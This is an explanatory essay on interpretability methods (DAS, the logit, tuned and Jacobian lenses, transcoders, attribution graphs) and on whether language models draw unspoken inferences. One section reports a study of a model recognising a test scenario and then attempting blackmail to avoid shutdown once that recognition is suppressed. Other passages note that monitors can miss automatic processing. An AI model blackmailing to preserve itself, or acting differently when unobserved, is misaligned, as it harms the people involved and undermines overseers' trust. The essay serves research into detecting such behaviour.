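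The same check gave a different result for BERT. Each pair of sentences differed in one word, such as "someone in a taxi" and "someone in a car", and the model judged whether the second sentence followed from the first. At layer 9, DAS found a subspace with an IIA of 1.00 for whether the first sentence's word entails the second's. But this subspace contained smaller ones for the identities of the two words, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The larger subspace was therefore a "data structure" that stored the two words side by side, so a perfect IIA can't show by itself that the model has already drawn the conclusion.

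In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) tried the addition problem on a real transformer. They fine-tuned the 12-layer GPT-2 small until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10 without a mistake. At every layer, they used DAS to look for 256 dimensions that behaved like one of the numbers, the sum of two of them, or the total.

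The researchers could find each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In between, the sum of the first two numbers fitted only partially, but better than the sums of the other two pairs, probably because the model has access to the first number while it processes the second, but not to the third. The total fitted perfectly at every layer, but swapping everything that matters produces that result trivially. So even on a task this simple, the researchers didn't find a layer where the model had clearly added two numbers but not yet the third.

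Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the model is in different states for different inputs. They propose describing it with several algorithms, each covering the inputs it fits, and leaving the remaining inputs without any intermediate. This makes explicit the trade-off between how many inputs a researcher explains and how accurately. But a partial fit may also occur because the model holds the intermediate sum in a form that a single linear subspace can't isolate, or keeps a second copy outside the 256 dimensions.

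### Dormant pathways

A swap can also produce the expected behavior through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that changing a subspace can make a model behave as if a feature had changed, even when the model doesn't normally use that subspace to carry the feature. The swap may activate a "dormant parallel pathway".

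Three neurons are enough to show how. Let a network receive a number x and simply repeat it:

h1 = x, h2 = 0, h3 = x

answer = h3 + 2 × h2

The network doesn't use h1. It would use h2, but h2 is always 0. The number gets to the answer through h3.

A probe along the direction made of equal parts of h1 and h2 reads x perfectly, because h1 contains x. If the base is 3 and the source is 7, the neurons hold (3, 0, 3) and (7, 0, 7). To match the source along this direction, the swap has to add 2 to both h1 and h2, which gives (5, 2, 3). The answer is then 3 + 2 × 2 = 7, as predicted, and the same happens for any other pair of numbers. A researcher could therefore have a perfect probe and an IIA of 1.00 and still be wrong about how the network carries x.

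Swapping the two neurons separately exposes the problem in this case. Replacing h1 changes nothing because the network ignores it, and replacing h2 changes nothing because its value is 0 in both runs. The original swap has an effect only because it adds variation in h1 to h2. It also creates an activation, (5, 2, 3), that the network never produces on its own.

Makelov and colleagues argue that swapping subspaces needs additional evidence before a researcher can call a subspace faithful to the model's computation. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including several of the researchers behind DAS, published a reply in 2024. According to the summary in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), they argue that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the method rather than a basic flaw in it, and that what counts as an illusion depends on the definition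 of causality.

The point about definitions is fair. The direction in the example can control the answer, and a subspace may include some unused directions and still be the one the model relies on. If h2 had also held x, swapping h2 alone would have changed the answer, and there would be no illusion. But to measure inference, we need to know whether the model used the value in an ordinary run, and h2 in the example never carries anything in one. So after Wu and colleagues' reply, we still need to check the parts of a subspace separately, and to check whether a swap leaves the activation within its usual range.

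### Can any network match any algorithm?

DAS uses a rotation, which is a linear map, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. A model might store an intermediate value in a form that only a nonlinear map can isolate. Sutter and colleagues proved that if researchers allow any reversible alignment map, then under five assumptions, every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves it.

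The first assumption is that the possible inputs are countable, as finite strings of text are. The second is that no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer. The paper proves that this almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if rounding is ignored. The third is that, for each possible answer, every layer has some activation that leads to it. The fourth is that the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one dimension to spare in each layer. The fifth is that the network already gives the right answers. All five are plausible for a large language model on a task it can do.

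The proof turns the alignment map into a lookup table. Since each activation comes from only one input, the map can assign to it whatever values the algorithm would compute for that input. For the input 2, 3 and 4, it assigns s = 5 and keeps the remaining information in the spare dimensions. A swap then produces a mixture, such as "s = 6, but otherwise 2, 3 and 4". The map has to turn this mixture back into an activation, which can be any unused one that makes the later layers output 10. One is always available because there are only countably many mixtures but uncountably many activations that lead to any given answer.

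Such a map would pass every test even if the network never added a and b, because the map itself would carry out the algorithm. The powerful probe had the same problem, since it could work out the state of the light from the two coin tosses by itself. Intervening on the network doesn't automatically solve this problem.

The lookup table in the proof is too complicated to learn in practice, so Sutter and colleagues also trained nonlinear maps, using reversible neural networks. They first repeated the experiment with two pairs of objects. The IIA fell sharply by the third layer when they used rotations, as it had in the original study, but was almost perfect at every layer when they used nonlinear maps. Even on a network with random weights, the most complex map reached an IIA of more than 0.8, compared with about 0.5 by chance.

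The team also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Nonlinear maps perfectly aligned untrained models of every size with this algorithm, even though those models can't do the task and so don't satisfy the theorem's last assumption. In the largest model, the alignment from an eight-layer map was close to perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000.

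Practical maps do have limits. The algorithm that copies the first object still scored about 0.5 with a nonlinear map. The map fitted its training examples with an IIA above 0.99 when there were only 1,000 of them, but with 1.28 million it never got above 0.55, even on its training examples. It was probably too small to memorise so many cases.

#### Keeping the map honest

The obvious response is to go back to linear maps. Sutter and colleagues' results give this some support, because rotations came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and their IIA roughly followed the model's accuracy during training. But they say they can't turn the intuition in favor of linear maps into a formal argument. They describe a dilemma in which a linear map may miss what a model does, while an unrestricted one can find almost anything.

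Only experiments can show how much a linear map would miss. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model. Some features need more than one dimension, but that alone doesn't prevent DAS from finding them. Days of the week arranged in a circle, for example, still fit in a flat two-dimensional subspace. Nonlinear codes do exist in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences. The lack of examples in large models is only modest evidence that none exist, because researchers have mostly looked with linear tools.

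Linear maps need controls too, because they can also find things that aren't there. When Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks, it failed on small ones, but the IIA rose once the hidden layer was far larger than the 16-dimensional input, which gave DAS more random structure to search. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) likewise found in *CausalGym* that DAS could make language models produce arbitrary input-output pairings.

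Theorists have since tried to narrow down which maps should count. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) acknowledges that several alignments can exist between the same pair of models, and requires its representations to have linear maps that can't stretch any vector. This would rule out a map that depends on magnifying tiny differences between activations, as a lookup table might. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) shows why some such restriction has to be added to the basic definition. If an algorithm is an exact abstraction of a network, it is also an exact abstraction of any reversible recoding of that network, so the definition doesn't favour the coordinates in which the network's steps are simple.

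Researchers could also use knowledge of the subject to restrict the hypotheses. The position paper *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* suggests taking them from linguistic theory, which already has explicit rules for sounds, word forms and sentence structure. Such a rule makes predictions about words that the researcher didn't use to find the alignment, but it constrains the map only if the researcher tests those predictions. Otherwise, a flexible map could fit a well-motivated rule as easily as an arbitrary one.

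Sutter and colleagues ran a test like that in an appendix. In their main experiment, the training and test sentences were different but could share names. When they tested with names that weren't in the training sentences, the nonlinear map no longer worked on the untrained 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model, it still worked perfectly, and a rotation did reasonably well. They tried this at only one layer of one model, so the result isn't conclusive. But unlike the original test, this one distinguished a model that can do the task from one that can't. The equivalent for the spider sentence would be to learn the alignment on some animals and test it on others.

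## Can a readout catch the unspoken steps?

A readout that listed a model's unspoken steps would spare researchers from having to guess a step before testing it, as they must with an interchange intervention. Researchers have mostly tried to build one using two-step factual questions, where the unspoken step is an ordinary name. In 2024, Sohee Yang and colleagues used prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", which a model can complete by identifying Stevie Wonder and then recalling his mother. They tested whether describing Stevie Wonder made a model recall his name internally, and whether strengthening that recall helped it use what it knew about him. They found substantial evidence for the first step, which grew with model size, and moderate evidence for the second, which didn't grow. For some kinds of relation, though, more than 80% of prompts showed both steps.

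The same year, Eden Biran and colleagues studied when each step happens. Given "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", they found that models identify John Lennon in early layers and answer the question in later ones. The second step can therefore start too late, in layers that no longer hold the fact it needs. To test this, the team copied activations from later layers back into earlier ones, which gave the model more layers to work with. For up to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong, at least one of the many copies tried produced the right answer. Because a single success was enough, the figure probably overstates how often a late second step caused the error.

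### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens, which reads an earlier activation as if it came from the last layer, can be written as

lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(h))

W_U is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, norm is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The lens works poorly when the middle layers use different directions from the last layer.

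Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, called the logit lens useful but "often brittle". Before the readout, their tuned lens multiplies the activation by a matrix and adds a constant vector, both fitted separately for each layer so that the readout predicts the model's final output. It was more reliable and predictive than the logit lens on models of up to 20 billion parameters. But predicting the output is a poor goal for finding unspoken steps, because a perfect tuned lens would show "eight" at every layer on the spider question.

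In July 2026, Anthropic published a lens built on a different principle. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the Jacobian, a matrix that lists how much each number in the final layer changes per small change in each number at an earlier layer. They average it:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t)

The average runs over positions t, over every position t′ from t onwards, and over a thousand passages of ordinary text. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, is then

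lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J h))

If J is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, this is the logit lens.

Averaging separates "spider" from "eight". Suppose that a push along the "spider" direction raises the score of the word "spider" by 0.5 in every passage, and raises the score of "eight" by 5 but only in the one passage in a thousand that asks for a number of legs. A Jacobian computed on the spider question alone would rank "eight" first, but the averaged Jacobian ranks "spider" first, with 0.5 against 0.005 for "eight".

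Each word has its own direction in the activations, called its J-lens vector, which is roughly the average gradient of that word's score. Unlike a linear probe's weights, this vector depends on how the later layers respond. But once J is computed, the reading depends only on the activation, as a probe's does. The reading shows what such an activation tends to make the model say, which may differ from what the activation does in this run.

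A question about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun shows how the three lenses differ. The J-lens ranks "color" first in the early middle layers, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also finds "Mars" and "red", but gives meaningless fragments before layer 58 (Gurnee and colleagues number layers by percentage of depth, from 0 to 100). The tuned lens shows "red" from layer 38 onwards and ranks "Mars" lower. Over six sets of prompts with known intermediates, the J-lens recovered the most of them, although its lead over the logit lens on two-step questions was modest.

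Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, an outside interpretability researcher, to review the work. Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) attributes the tuned lens's failure to correlation. A regression learns whatever usually follows when a model represents basketball, including associations that later layers have yet to compute. A derivative measures the effect of an infinitesimal change, which is too small to trigger that later processing.

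### Changing "spider" to "ant"

The same vectors allow an intervention. To exchange "spider" for "ant", Gurnee and colleagues put the two J-lens vectors side by side in a matrix V and find how much of each the activation contains:

c = V⁺h

h′ = h + V(c_swapped − c)

The pseudoinverse V⁺ computes both amounts together because the two vectors may overlap. If the activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", the swap removes 2.5 units of "spider" and adds 2.5 of "ant". It doesn't change the part of the activation at right angles to both vectors.

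For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, and the swap changes the model's top answer from "8" to "6". The team repeated this on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. The answer changed to the predicted one in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. With only 50 prompts, the gap between the models could be partly chance. A swap counted as a success only if it produced the one predicted answer, so even 54% is strong evidence that the model uses the unspoken step.

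Such a swap could succeed without a second step if the "spider" vector contains a little "8" and the "ant" vector a little "6", because swapping the animals would also swap the answers. In that case, swapping "8" for "6" directly should start to work at the same depth. The team tried both kinds of swap at different depths in Sonnet 4.5. Among successful trials, swapping the intermediate took effect a median of about 17% earlier than swapping the answer.

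Nanda considers a subtler version, in which a model completing "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is" might work out a general Frenchness and, separately, that the answer should be a capital. Adding the two could give "Paris" without the model looking up France's capital. Nanda says the difference in timing counts against this too, because "France" and "Paris" would share the Frenchness, so swapping either should work equally well. In Nanda's reproduction on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, however, the two swaps were comparably effective on some prompts. The two-step account therefore fits some questions less well than the typical one.

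Other swaps changed plans rather than facts. Given "The soldier marched into the night," Claude planned to rhyme with "fight" and wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." With "fight" swapped for "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also influenced the word before it. In another test, the prompt described a past choice between A and B, stated that the result had made the model happy or sad, and requested a single letter. At the end of the prompt, the lens showed words such as "repeat" or "switch", and swapping them reversed the choice. Nanda found this especially convincing because the model has no obvious reason to represent "switch" at a full stop except to use it later.

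#### Order and composition

Arithmetic gives a longer chain of steps. To complete "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 has to compute 21, then 42, then 49. At first, all three numbers rise together in the J-lens rankings, but 21 reaches the top around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers.

The team checked this order without the lens. They took the average activation over prompts where the first sum was some other number, subtracted the average where it was 21, and added the difference at a single layer. This changed the answer as predicted around layer 71 and had no effect earlier or later. The same intervention on 42 worked around layer 79, and on 49 only in the last few layers. Because the two methods agree, the order is unlikely to be an artefact of the lens.

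A further test, on Sonnet 4.5, shows that the steps combine. Replacing 42 with 63 made 70 the model's top answer (63 + 7), while replacing 21 with 63 raised the probability of 133 (63 × 2 + 7). The same number led to different answers depending on which intermediate it replaced, so the model wasn't just pushing "63" towards the output. The lens also showed "doubled", and replacing that with "tripled" changed the answer to 70 (21 × 3 + 7). A nested swap could confirm that the doubled value becomes 126 on the way to 133.

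The lens detected the result of the first addition but not the addition itself. Swapping the J-lens vectors for 4 or 17 had essentially no effect on the answer, although the model must use both numbers, so it apparently adds them in a form that the lens doesn't read.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether one vector can serve several questions. They made the same swap, replacing the "France" vector with the "China" vector, on prompts about France's capital, language and continent. The answers became China's capital, language and continent. Across all the country questions, 42 of 48 swaps gave the predicted answer. Because these prompts name France, the test covers only the second step of an inference.

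The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category, and only 76 of 192 swaps succeeded. Swaps worked best for countries, sometimes for months, rarely for animals and never for number words. Doubling the strength of the swap raised the total to 101. Swaps failed mainly when the activation contained little of the original word's J-lens vector, and the model then usually kept its original answer. Either the model handles small numbers through a different mechanism, or it represents them along directions that don't match the lens's vectors for number words.

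### The small part of a probe that matters

A J-lens vector might be one of many directions that work equally well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built ordinary probes for the unspoken intermediates and split each probe into two parts.

For a question whose unspoken intermediate is China, the team collected other prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different things about it. They averaged the activations for these prompts and subtracted the average over all the intermediates. This gave them a probe direction for "China" computed without the J-lens. They then looked for the combination of 25 J-lens vectors, with no negative weights, that came closest to this direction. That combination typically accounted for only 10 to 15% of the probe's variance (its squared length).

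They could now swap China for France along either part. Over 90 two-step questions, the results were:

| What the team swapped | Answers that changed as predicted |
|---|---|
| the J-lens vectors themselves | 60% |
| the part of the probe made of J-lens vectors | 61% |
| the remainder of the probe | 28% |
| the remainder, with the lens coordinates held fixed | 6% |

The last row shows a test of whether the remainder acts on its own. Changing the remainder at one layer could cause a later layer to compute "France" and write it along the J-lens vectors. To prevent this, the team held the activation's amounts of the relevant J-lens vectors at their values from the unaltered run. The success rate fell from 28% to 6%, so most of the remainder's effect had passed through the directions the lens reads.

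This is a problem for the ordinary probe, because at least 85% of it lies in directions that have little effect by themselves, and a probe can still read accurately from such directions. The two-copy example, in which a probe relied on the copy that later layers ignored, is no longer just a theoretical possibility.

Holding the lens coordinates fixed keeps "China" in place while the remainder points to "France", so the two parts conflict. The 6% shows that the lens part outweighs the remainder when they disagree, but it doesn't prove that the remainder contributes nothing. Suppose that later layers add up the evidence from both, with 60% of the weight on the lens part and 40% on the remainder. "China" would win every time, and the remainder would score 0% despite supplying 40% of the evidence.

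Removing lens content on a larger scale also hurt multi-step reasoning most. At each position, across a band of layers, the team deleted the activation's component along the ten strongest J-lens vectors. They spared words that the model was about to output, so that the deletion wouldn't just stop it from answering. When the deletion covered the widest band of layers, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on two-step questions fell from nearly perfect to near zero, but it could still classify sentiment, answer multiple-choice questions and extract answers from a passage. The deletion hurt performance on math word problems much less when the model could write out its working, as one would expect if written steps replaced the unspoken ones.

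### The same reading, used and unused

The most informative result for static probes involves a fact that is easy to read but that the model uses only some of the time. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, without naming the language, and asked it to do one of four tasks: name the language, answer a question that depended on it (such as naming a famous author who wrote in it), continue the passage, or say whether the passage switched languages partway through. Across eight passages, the language's name appeared in the J-lens at similar rates in all four tasks.

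They then swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French". The famous author changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, the word for "hello" from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and the pre-euro currency from the peseta to the franc. The answers changed on essentially every trial. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and still detected a French sentence inserted into it.

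A probe for "Spanish" would give nearly the same reading in all of these tasks, so no threshold on its score could separate the tasks where the reading matters from those where it doesn't.

However, the swap covered only the question's tokens, so the model could still draw on the passage itself to continue in Spanish. The experiment shows that "Spanish" at the question's tokens doesn't control the continuation, but "Spanish" might still have an effect at other tokens.

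The lens can also show nothing although the model is using the information. Given text with lines of a fixed width, Claude starts new lines in about the right places, which requires some record of how many characters it has written. While it continued such a passage, no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping every count in the forties for one in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared at twenty positions, the model answered "46", and the same swap changed the answer to "65". When they asked for the first letter of the count, numbers appeared at even more positions, and the swap changed the answer from "F" (forty) to "S" (sixty).

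The pattern held across eleven passages. Gurnee and colleagues distinguish "automatic" processing, which can bypass the lens's directions, from flexible reasoning, which passes through them. They acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will use which kind of processing. A habit that training has reinforced enough could become automatic and disappear from the readout, so anyone monitoring the model could miss it.

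Two readouts of the same property can also disagree about whether it is present. The team showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine that the code was Python. The J-lens reading for "Python" rose sharply, but a probe for Python code, with its J-lens component removed, hardly moved. Real Python code moved that probe by several standard deviations. The instruction changed what the model was ready to output about the code but barely changed the rest of its representation of the code. A probe trained on real examples of each language would mix these two parts of the representation.

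A readable word can also help the model say something at one depth and avoid saying it at another. On prompts that implied a country or other concept without naming it, the researchers deleted the concept's J-lens vector. Deleting it in the late layers made the model less likely to name the concept, whatever the instruction. When they deleted it in the early part of the middle layers, the model could still name the concept, but it failed about five times as often when asked to name something else.

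#### An unspoken "this is a test"

The audits cheema described did not estimate how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior. Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to estimate this for a single scenario, in which an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, before the model had written anything. When the researchers deleted the vectors for such words, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, or 7%.

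The silent recognition may not be the only cause of that. The deletion also cut how often the model *wrote* that the scenario was a test, from 71% of runs to 3%. Nanda points out that the intervention may just prevent the model from writing certain words, and that whether those words appear affects everything it writes afterwards. Most of the single-answer tests avoid this problem because they don't let the model write out its reasoning first.

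### Where the lens is blind

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can name only concepts that are single tokens. It shows "blackmail" as the fragment "black", and photosynthesis as "phot" at best. To get around this, Gurnee and colleagues built a "template lens" for about 12,700 common words. Claude wrote short passages that stopped just before each word would naturally appear, and the team averaged the activations there. They then subtracted the average for all the other words and multiplied by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix. On questions with longer intermediate concepts, the template lens kept working while the J-lens deteriorated. For example, replacing Tchaikovsky with Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from "Russian" to "German".

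Multiplying by the inverse covariance is also what a least-squares probe does. The template lens is essentially a probe for what the model is about to say, and a result called Stein's lemma gives the conditions under which such a probe would match an average gradient:

average of ∇g(x) = Σ⁻¹ × average of g(x)(x − μ)

Here x is the activation, μ and Σ are its mean and covariance, and g is the probability of the word. The left side is roughly what the J-lens measures, and the right side is the probe. The two sides are equal if the activations follow a Gaussian distribution and g depends smoothly on x alone. Neither condition holds exactly in a language model, since activations aren't Gaussian and other positions also affect the output. Like the tuned lens, the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer.

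Averaging over contexts can also hide effects. If a direction raises a word's score in half of all contexts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, its average effect is zero, and the lens will miss it however strong the effect is in each context. Nanda adds that a concept written by one circuit and read by only one other doesn't need a shared direction. The lens is therefore best at finding intermediates that many parts of the model use, and it could miss a specialised chain of reasoning.

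A list of words also doesn't show how the words are related. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" might all appear in a readout without showing that eight is the number of legs, or that the model used "spider" to get it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this, which is why they base their case for inference on the swaps.

The lens also doesn't always pick out the right value. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* found that probes work better where the J-lens responds strongly to direction words. It also tested whether the lens alone could predict a model's next move through a grid. On GPT-OSS-20B, choosing whichever of the four moves the lens ranked highest gave a balanced accuracy of 0.266, compared with 0.25 for guessing. A linear probe at the same layer reached 0.800 at the positions where the lens responded most strongly. The lens could show where information about direction was available, but extracting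 the direction itself required a trained probe.

### Better lenses and outside tests

In the first third of a model's layers, J-lens readouts are mostly noise. Either the early layers hold nothing the model could put into words, or errors build up as the method works backwards from the final layer. The Alignment Forum post *R-lens* tests the second possibility by changing how the lens assigns credit during the backward pass. For example, if an MLP multiplies 2 by 3, ordinary derivatives credit each factor with the full 6, so the credits add up to 12 for an output of 6. The R-lens credits each factor with 3. It also holds the scaling in normalisation steps constant and treats each nonlinear function as a fixed multiplier.

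On "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the R-lens ranked "Japan" above "sushi" at layer 2, while the J-lens first did so at layer 14. The post calls it "clearly false" that the early layers have nothing to read out. That seems right, but "sushi" may bring up "Japan" at layer 2 in any sentence, simply by association. The deletion tests are better evidence that the models use the intermediate step. On 30 two-step questions, deleting the R-lens vector for the intermediate lowered accuracy much more than deleting the J-lens or logit-lens vector on nearly every model. The readouts improved most on the largest model tested, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and not at all on the smallest ones.

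The layer at which "Japan" first becomes readable depends on the readout method, and it differs by twelve layers between two versions of the same method. The order in which intermediates appear therefore needs a check like the one on 21, 42 and 49.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, introduced the J++ lens that October. The J-lens weights all positions equally, including some whose derivatives are very noisy. The J++ lens groups similar activations into clusters, computes a Jacobian for each, and combines them with learned weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. It also adopts the R-lens's backward pass and filters out spurious words. These changes reduce the noise, but the result is still one matrix per layer, averaged over contexts. It found the intermediates in the researchers' tests more reliably than either predecessor, though they present the work as preliminary.

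Outside groups have reproduced the basic findings on open models. Nanda reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, and Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* lets anyone inspect the spider question on a Qwen model. The LessWrong post *J-Lens* reports a failure on GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. The J-lens ranked the correct answer in the thousands through the first several layers, and below the logit lens at every layer tested. That measure is unfair to the J-lens, because the original paper also found it the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token. But the post reports that the J-lens also lost on the task where the theory behind it predicts an advantage. The post fitted the lens to 30 passages and then 150, fewer than Anthropic's thousand, but as few as ten were enough to beat the other lenses on Sonnet 4.5. A likelier explanation than too little data is that small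 models keep fewer intermediates in this form, which would also limit how far results from Claude carry over.

Monitoring is a harder test, because the lens has to provide information that a reader couldn't get from the text. A commenter under Nanda's review used a public J-lens for Qwen2.5-7B to detect when a model silently followed a hint. It scored 0.746 on held-out cases, compared with 0.690 for a classifier based on word frequencies. The difference was smaller than the margin the commenter had set in advance. Nanda expects the lens to be most useful for generating hypotheses about odd behaviour, which other methods can then test.

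## Can the steps between layers be traced?

Probes and lenses read states, such as "spider" at one layer and "eight" at a later one, but not the operation that turns "spider" into "eight". In the notation for a two-step inference, z = f(x) and then y = g(z, x), readouts are used to find z and y, but the inference is in f and g. Several research groups have therefore turned to studying which parts of a model respond to a given state, what those parts add to the residual stream, and which later parts respond to the addition.

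### One connection at a time

Activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another, can show where a state matters but not which later component uses it, because every later layer receives the altered stream. Path patching narrows the change to a single connection by altering only what one component receives from another.

Suppose component A outputs 2, component B triples whatever it gets from A, and the model's answer is A + B, which is 8. In a second run, A outputs 5. Copying the 5 into the first run everywhere gives 5 + 15 = 20. If only B receives the 5, the answer is 2 + 15 = 17. If only the final sum receives it, the answer is 5 + 6 = 11. So 9 of the total change of 12 passes through B, and 3 bypasses it. A researcher can do the same in a transformer because each block only adds to the stream, which makes it possible to subtract A's old output from B's input and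 add the new one. (The shares needn't add up so neatly there, because real components aren't linear.)

In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They found a circuit of 26 attention heads, some of which detect the repeated name while others copy the other name to the output. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, notes that such methods have not generalised to larger models. Even GPT-2 Small, with 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, has about 11,000 possible connections, without separating them by token position.

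### Replacing the MLPs

A whole MLP block does too many different things to count as one step of an inference. Sparse autoencoders split states into smaller parts, but they don't split the operations that turn one state into the next. A typical autoencoder feature combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so it is hard to work out how a feature before the MLP affects one after it.

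Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda addressed this in *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024) by training a substitute for the MLP. A transcoder takes the MLP's input and learns to reproduce its output. It has more units than the MLP has neurons, but only a few are active at a time. Each unit, or feature, reads from one direction and writes to another, so it may correspond to a single step in the computation. The largest model they studied had 1.4 billion parameters.

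Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a cross-layer version. Its features read the stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

features at layer ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc × stream at layer ℓ)

MLP output at layer ℓ ≈ sum over layers ℓ′ ≤ ℓ of W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) × features at layer ℓ′

JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training penalises reconstruction errors and also penalises active features, so that few are active at once. Putting the features in place of the MLPs produces a "replacement model". With 10 million features, the replacement for an 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. (The team tested only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so easy cases don't inflate the figure.)

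A substitute that disagrees half the time is a poor guide to any particular answer, so the team corrects it for each prompt they study. They add back whatever the transcoder missed, in the form of "error nodes", and fix the attention weights and the rescaling at their original values. The corrected model reproduces the original's outputs exactly on that prompt, and its features affect each other in a simple way:

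contribution of s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

A feature's value before the threshold is the sum of the contributions it receives. An attribution graph maps these contributions from the prompt's tokens, through the features, to the possible outputs. A short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a pruning program estimates each node's total influence on the output across all paths and discards the weakest nodes. With the default settings, the pruned graph has about a tenth as many nodes and explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

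### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model completes the sentence with "Austin". The researchers sorted the features in the graph into groups by hand and found a two-step route. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" activate a "say a capital" group, which promotes naming a capital. The "Texas" and "say a capital" groups together activate "say Austin".

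The graph also contains a shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin" that doesn't pass through "Texas". Suppose, with invented numbers, that "say Austin" receives 4 units of input from "Texas", 3 from "say a capital" and 1 directly from "Dallas". The model would then be using both routes, with the shortcut supplying an eighth of the total. A model can therefore draw an inference and use a shortcut for the same answer, with each contributing a different amount.

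The graph describes the corrected replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself by setting groups of features to a negative multiple of their usual values. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave an answer that wasn't a capital. They also replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

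A probe for "Texas" couldn't rule out that the model reached "Austin" entirely through the shortcut. The interventions show that "Texas" depends on "Dallas", that the request for a capital arrives separately, and that a later step combines "Texas" with that request. The J-lens swaps had already shown that changing an intermediate changes the answer, but they didn't show what produced the intermediate or what the model combined it with.

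The suppression tests don't show how changing a feature would normally affect other features directly within the altered layers, because the researchers hold the MLP outputs in those layers at values they have set. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge this and put more weight on changes in the model's answers. The swap to California doesn't measure the shortcut either, because the researchers push "Texas" below zero and add "California" at a strength they choose. Cutting only the connection from "Texas" to "say Austin", as in path patching, would give a better estimate of how much the model normally relies on that connection.

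#### Steps that nobody would have guessed

Graphs can also reveal intermediates that a researcher wouldn't think to probe for. To add 36 and 59, Haiku uses parallel paths. One works out the last digit, using a feature that responds to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Others estimate the rough size of the sum, and the model combines the results to reach 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model confidently answered 98, which keeps the tens digit and has the last digit of 9 + 9. (Suppressing the final 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 that the same reasoning predicts, so the explanation is incomplete.)

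The team at first mistook the "6 plus 9" feature for one that represents a sum ending in 5, because of the text that followed it in their examples. The first feature represents the premises and the second represents the conclusion, but they are easy to confuse if you look only at when they are active. The mistake was discovered because addition is simple enough to test on every pair of two-digit numbers. Nobody has a similarly complete test for features that represent something like refusal.

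### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published case studies are successes, so they show that a model can reason in two steps but not how often it does.

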